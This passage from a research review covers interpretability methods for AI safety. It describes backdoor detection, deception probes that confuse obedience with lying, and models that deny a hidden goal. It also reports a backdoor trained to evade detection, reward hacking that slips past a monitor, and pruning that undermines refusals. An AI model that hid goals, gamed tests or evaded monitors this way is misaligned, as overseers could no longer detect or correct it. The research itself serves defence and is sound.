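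**Activation-matched fine-tuning.** Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, audit a finished model instead of monitoring it in use. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's residual stream at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences between their streams:

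$$\sum_l\left\|x_l^{\text{copy}}-x_l^{\text{suspect}}\right\|$$

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so a benchmark doesn't reveal the hidden behaviour. For the same reason, the copy doesn't learn it, and this method works because the two models then diverge when the trigger appears.

Prompts related to the trigger also score unusually high. One backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, none of which contained this exact trigger, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 3.27 standard deviations above the average. An auditor could use such scores to search for the trigger, but not if it is an arbitrary password, which has no related prompts. The signal was strong for deliberate underperformance and weak for censorship, especially in DeepSeek.

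Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, and concluded that it could do so only by sacrificing the behaviour. At one setting, though, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers, a rate that would still be dangerous in a coding model that inserted security holes.

### What are the probes detecting?

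A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions could learn to recognise the instruction or the character the model is playing. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues collected false answers from models playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and true answers from the same models in their usual role. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained like Goldowsky-Dill's separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.862, but this fell to 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. The AUROC of Cooney's "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually gave true answers higher deception scores than false ones.

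One reason seems to be that the probes track obedience. In another test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.170 on such pairs. The researchers trained a new probe on data that included examples where the system prompt demanded a false answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt, and perfectly on the obedience test. Some confusions probably remain unknown, because on Gemma 4 the "did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all the tests for specific confusions but only 0.171 with a shared character prompt.

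Subject matter can also cause a monitor to make errors. Min and colleagues tested their detector on plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak. It flagged 27% of them on Llama and 92% on the larger Qwen, so a flag may mean only that the topic is unusual.

A better control keeps the words the same and changes the model's knowledge or goals. *The Geometry of Lies* does this with denials of knowledge, comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although only one had been trained to have it. Using only the activations, the axial probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The wording can't explain this, but some other difference between the two models might. In a second test, they kept the model the same and compared denials of its own goal with denials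 of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was at least 0.904 for five of eight models, though the topic of the goal might have helped the probe. Each test largely controls for the other's possible confound.

However, the probe did no better than asking each model whether it had been truthful and measuring how likely it was to admit a lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the question. The researchers also trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with false-alarm rates of 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would find almost nothing, so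 testing with a probe before release can still miss goals that appear only under rare conditions.

There may also be no single signal for all kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes designed for one type of deception ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases, apparently because they partly detect something the types share. But *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on types of lie they were not trained on, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

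None of these controls isolates intent. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. For example, researchers could tell a coding agent that the user has already seen the failed tests. An agent that claimed success to mislead the user would have reason to stop, while one with a conditioned habit might keep claiming it. Researchers could then check whether a probe responds differently in the two cases.

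Awareness of being tested is the least studied of these problems. A capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors, tell obvious lies during it and save subtler ones for real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection. If a probe's deceptive examples came from contrived scenarios and its honest ones from ordinary conversations, it could learn to detect the model's awareness of a test instead of deception. To check for this, researchers would need honest and deceptive examples in both settings. A probe that detected only awareness of a test would then give high scores to honest answers in contrived scenarios and miss lies in ordinary conversations.

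## Changing a value by editing part of a network

A developer who wants to change a value usually wants a surgical change, meaning one that alters a single tendency and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose a coding model inserts security holes, and a developer edits part of the network to stop it. The edit is surgical if it passes four tests:

- The target behaviour changes, so the model inserts far fewer holes.
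- Other behaviour stays the same. The model still writes working code and still refuses to forge invoices.
- The change holds on new inputs, including programming languages and wordings that nobody used in designing the edit.
- The change survives further training, whether someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose or deliberately tries to bring the holes back.

Most studies report on the first two tests, and fewer on the last.

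### Replacing five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All three became broadly misaligned. They asked whether the same attention heads were responsible for the misalignment in each copy.

For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction for misaligned answers at layer 23. They ran the original model and replaced one head's output at a time with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned model. A head scored highly if the replacement moved the original model's stream at layer 23 towards this direction. They ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five for each model.

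Three heads were in every top five: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18. All the chosen heads are in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If each top five were drawn at random from those 96, the expected number of heads in all three would be about 0.014.

Haseeb and Tahir then had each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its five chosen heads with those of the same heads in the original model, run on the same text.

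| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. In all three models, the chosen heads did better than all ten random sets. Random heads can look ineffective only because researchers haven't optimised the edits to them, as happened with truthfulness, but here every set received the same treatment. This is good evidence that the chosen heads carry more of the misalignment than other heads in the same layers, though it doesn't show that a better edit elsewhere would fail.

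Each percentage comes from 144 answers, 16 to each of only nine questions. Sampling more answers to the same questions provides little evidence about how the edit would do on others. When the researchers resampled the questions, the 95% interval for the medical model's improvement over random heads ran from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The nine questions come from a benchmark of questions that the medical model had answered in a misaligned way. On a broader set of 168 questions, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, but the replacement results don't cover that set.

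About 59% of the original misalignment remained in the medical model and a quarter in the other two. The search could not have found all the sources because it left out the MLPs, which the fine-tuning had also changed, and every head from layer 23 onwards.

The evidence on other behaviour is limited. The answers were at least as coherent as before, and scores on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one point. But the models scored between 20 and 22, and a model that always chose option C would have scored 20.

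The replacement also requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, rather than editing the weights. Because a head's output depends on its input as well as its own weights, some of what the replacement removed may have come from changes in earlier layers, as Haseeb and Tahir point out. To test whether the change survives further training, someone would first have to turn it into a lasting edit.

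### Installing a trait and removing it

Training can install the same trait at different depths. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code using an adapter on only one of its 64 layers. The model became strongly misaligned when that layer was about a third or two-thirds of the way through the network, and moderately misaligned when it was near the middle. An adapter four-fifths of the way through caused almost no misalignment. All the adapters made the model less coherent.

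The installed trait has a definite location in each of these models, since deleting the adapter restores the original model. But removing a misalignment direction from later layers also removes the trait, even though the weights of those layers have not changed. An auditor searching for influential heads might likewise find some that merely respond to the adapter's output.

The training method can affect what there is to find in a network. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with adapters of different ranks and by changing all the weights. They then asked questions unrelated to code, and used cosine similarity to measure whether training had moved the model's activations towards a direction for a misaligned persona.

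| Training method | Misaligned answers | Similarity to persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately, so training uses an existing persona that writes insecure code. When all the weights can change, training can build a dedicated circuit instead. In support of this, the fully fine-tuned model never showed more than 0.75% misalignment during training, so it doesn't seem to have used the persona and suppressed it later.

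The evidence for the circuit comes from behaviour and geometry and doesn't identify the circuit's parts. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the persona about as far as insecure code did, so the negative similarity isn't specific to insecure code. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment was low at every rank. If the explanation is right, removing the persona direction could eliminate broad misalignment in one model but leave another still writing insecure code, even though both learned from the same examples.

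Training on bad medical advice gave different results. Even full fine-tuning on it made about 22% of answers misaligned, and removing the persona direction from a 32-billion-parameter model after training roughly halved this rate. But when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting random directions instead gave misalignment rates of 15.5–19.4%.

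The researchers think the training compensated for the subtraction. For example, if a component of 3 along the persona direction fits the data best and they subtract 2 on every pass, the weights must learn to write 5. When the subtraction stops, the full 5 remains.

Projecting the direction out shouldn't cause this, because it erases everything the weights write along that direction. When Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out while training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. They attribute the contrast with the medical experiment to the training data. But the two experiments also differ in method and model size, and Nadaf eliminated misalignment by removing persona directions during training on bad advice, so the method may explain more of the contrast than the data do.

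### Pruning and safety training

Pruning a model to reduce the computation it needs can weaken its safety training. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing 3% of a model's parameters was enough to compromise its safety. Its own method protects the circuits that safe behaviour depends on, and the pruned models' refusal rates were up to 50% greater than with a standard method using the same amount of computation. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) also finds that pruning generally makes models less trustworthy, and that requiring the removed weights to follow a regular pattern reduces trustworthiness further.

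These studies removed scattered weights or units. The closest evidence on whole layers comes from *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which removes the attention part of up to 12 layers of Llama-2 and examines whether explanations of the model's answers remain faithful. One measure is how much the model's confidence drops without the words that an explanation marks as important. With 12 attention parts removed, that drop shrank from 0.282 to 0.076 on one reading test and grew from 0.092 to 0.217 on another. These changes didn't necessarily follow accuracy, so a benchmark score could miss them. The effect of deleting whole layers on honesty or refusal, which are different from faithful explanation, is less clear.

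Pruning can also strengthen safe behaviour if it targets the right weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that refusals on one test set rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a more detailed case, with evidence on all four tests. They score each weight $W$ by

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

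where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those important for ordinary tasks.

They removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply under several jailbreaks, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have this effect. The change carried over to new kinds of request, since removing weights chosen using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. General abilities mostly survived, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless financial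 questions. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so this edit fails the last test.

Orgad and colleagues found that these weights were easier to separate from useful ones in models that had gone through safety training. This may help a developer remove a harmful ability, but if refusal depends on a few neurons, an attacker can exploit the same kind of concentration. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, therefore try to spread safe behaviour out. During fine-tuning, they gradually remove the neurons it depends on and train the model to recover the behaviour through other neurons. This reduced the success rate of some pruning attacks by up to 90%. A value spread out in this way would be harder to remove, but presumably also harder to monitor at any one place.

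### Do edits survive further training?

Later fine-tuning can erase edits to a model's factual knowledge. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) finds that training only the edited layers can erase more edits than training every layer, while training only the other layers erases fewer. These edits therefore seem to depend on the edited layers, even if the original knowledge wasn't located in particular layers.

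A later edit can partly undo an earlier one. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower raised a small Qwen model's loss on it from 0.05 to 8.91. After two unrelated erasures, the loss was down to 4.85. For a single token, these losses correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 0.01% and 0.8%. The fact was still far from restored, but a developer who tested only after the first erasure would have overestimated how thorough it was.

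Some edits also fail the earlier tests. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing methods can make a model forget better than conventional unlearning does, though with some loss of general performance. ROME, the method in the Space Needle experiment, badly degraded models as the edits became more numerous or complex.

A model that has never had a trait can still learn it, so the fourth test must compare how fast a trait returns after an edit with how fast a similar model learns it from scratch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for knowledge of biology. A model trained on Wikipedia without articles on biology and related subjects took 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach an ordinary model's level. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method took only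 50 steps, so the unlearning had apparently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

Redundancy might contribute to this, since further training can bring a trait back through layers that the edit left alone.

### Building the location in during training

A developer could avoid having to find a trait by deciding in advance where training will put it. This is the idea behind gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced. The method applies a mask to each training example's gradient, so that only some weights can learn from that example. In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_i$ is

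$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,m_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For examples of the unwanted trait, $m_i$ is 1 in the assigned region and 0 elsewhere. The whole network can still run on these examples, but only the assigned region learns from them. After training, the developer deletes the region. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations instead of weights, but the purpose was the same.

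In one experiment, researchers assigned the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 20-layer model. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that coordinate, although the researchers had not assigned them to it. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. The researchers had chosen this direction before training, so they did not have to search for one afterwards.

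Removing an ability did more damage to the rest of the model. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 words related to virology to a small part of the early layers. Deleting this part raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text. They repaired the damage with 32 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, then briefly retrained the model on two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on virology text.

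Later versions are less damaging. Shilov and colleagues masked the weights' own gradients and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in every layer. They also switched the reserved parts off on some ordinary examples, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The penalty was equivalent to about 5–6% of the training computation. After they deleted the biology region, the model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on filtered data.

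Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate removable module for each of several fields, such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a single training run can provide models with different combinations of abilities. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering the training data. When half the examples had no label, their method worked better than filtering. With the modules removed, the model did as well on the excluded fields as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The modules increase the number of MLP parameters in use by up to 10%. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

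*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a trained model whose MLPs consist of many "experts", only a few of which run for each token, and tries to move hazardous knowledge into a removable group of these experts. It freezes the attention weights and other shared weights, and lets hazardous text change only the removable group and the router that chooses between experts. Ordinary text never uses that group.

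### Routing a behaviour

Cheating to obtain a reward is more like a value than facts about viruses are, because it is a tendency that can appear across many tasks. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to write an answer in code and a test to check that answer. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, or in subtler ways such as removing the rule that it may use each number only once. A monitor detected only the first kind.

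Penalising detected cheating stopped the model from writing fake tests, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of cases. The monitor would have reported no cheating.

Ward and colleagues instead added two adapters to every layer and planned to delete one after training. When they detected cheating in an attempt, they updated only the adapter they would delete. They updated both on all other attempts. They still rewarded the cheating, so training did not encourage the model to hide it. Before the deletion, the model wrote fake tests in up to 38% of cases. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any way, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When they trained both adapters on everything and deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the result depended on restricting the updates from detected cheating to one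 adapter.

They also trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' work on programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. The routing used labels for only a fifth of the cheating examples. On 99 new tasks, the resulting model never cheated, even when a prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. This result is impressive, but it comes from one training run. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and the version without routing solved more tasks. In other experiments too, models trained with routing often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties.

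The method needs some examples of the unwanted behaviour. A monitor can miss certain kinds of cheating, as it did here, but developers cannot route a deceptive policy they have never noticed or anticipated.

### Can a trait leak out of its region?

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from an example, but not what the rest of the network reads, because the assigned region writes to the same residual stream as everything else. If someone fails to label an example of the trait, the other weights also learn from it and may learn to produce the trait themselves.

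Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish assigned to a removable region. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. The figure stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and leakage was higher in smaller models.

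The shared stream may help to limit leakage. Suppose the assigned region raises the probability of the correct Spanish word from 10% to 90%. The error that drives learning at the output is one minus this probability, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This leaves much less error to change the other weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They did not see it in a design where only one module runs at a time, as expected if absorption depends on the modules adding their outputs together.

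Absorption may be weaker for behaviours. Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation between the two adapters' gradients that Shilov's team had found for Spanish. The 8-billion-parameter model may have avoided undetected cheating simply because it already earned full reward with fake tests, so other methods could not increase its reward. If the model had learned both kinds of cheating separately, deleting the adapter might have removed only the detected kind.

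Useful abilities can also end up in the region the developer deletes. In Ward's method, honest solutions update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them may be lost when one adapter is deleted. To limit this, the method also trains the model on a separate set of programming problems with only the permanent adapter switched on.

A behaviour can also depend on abilities that must stay in the shared part of the network. A model that inserts security holes in a bank's software must recognise the bank and know how vulnerable code works, and it needs both abilities for legitimate security work. The removable region might contain little more than the link between them. Deleting it would stop the behaviour, but further training might restore that link much faster than it could teach a model biology from scratch. The 350 steps that Shilov and colleagues measured for biology are therefore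 a poor guide to how long a value would stay removed.
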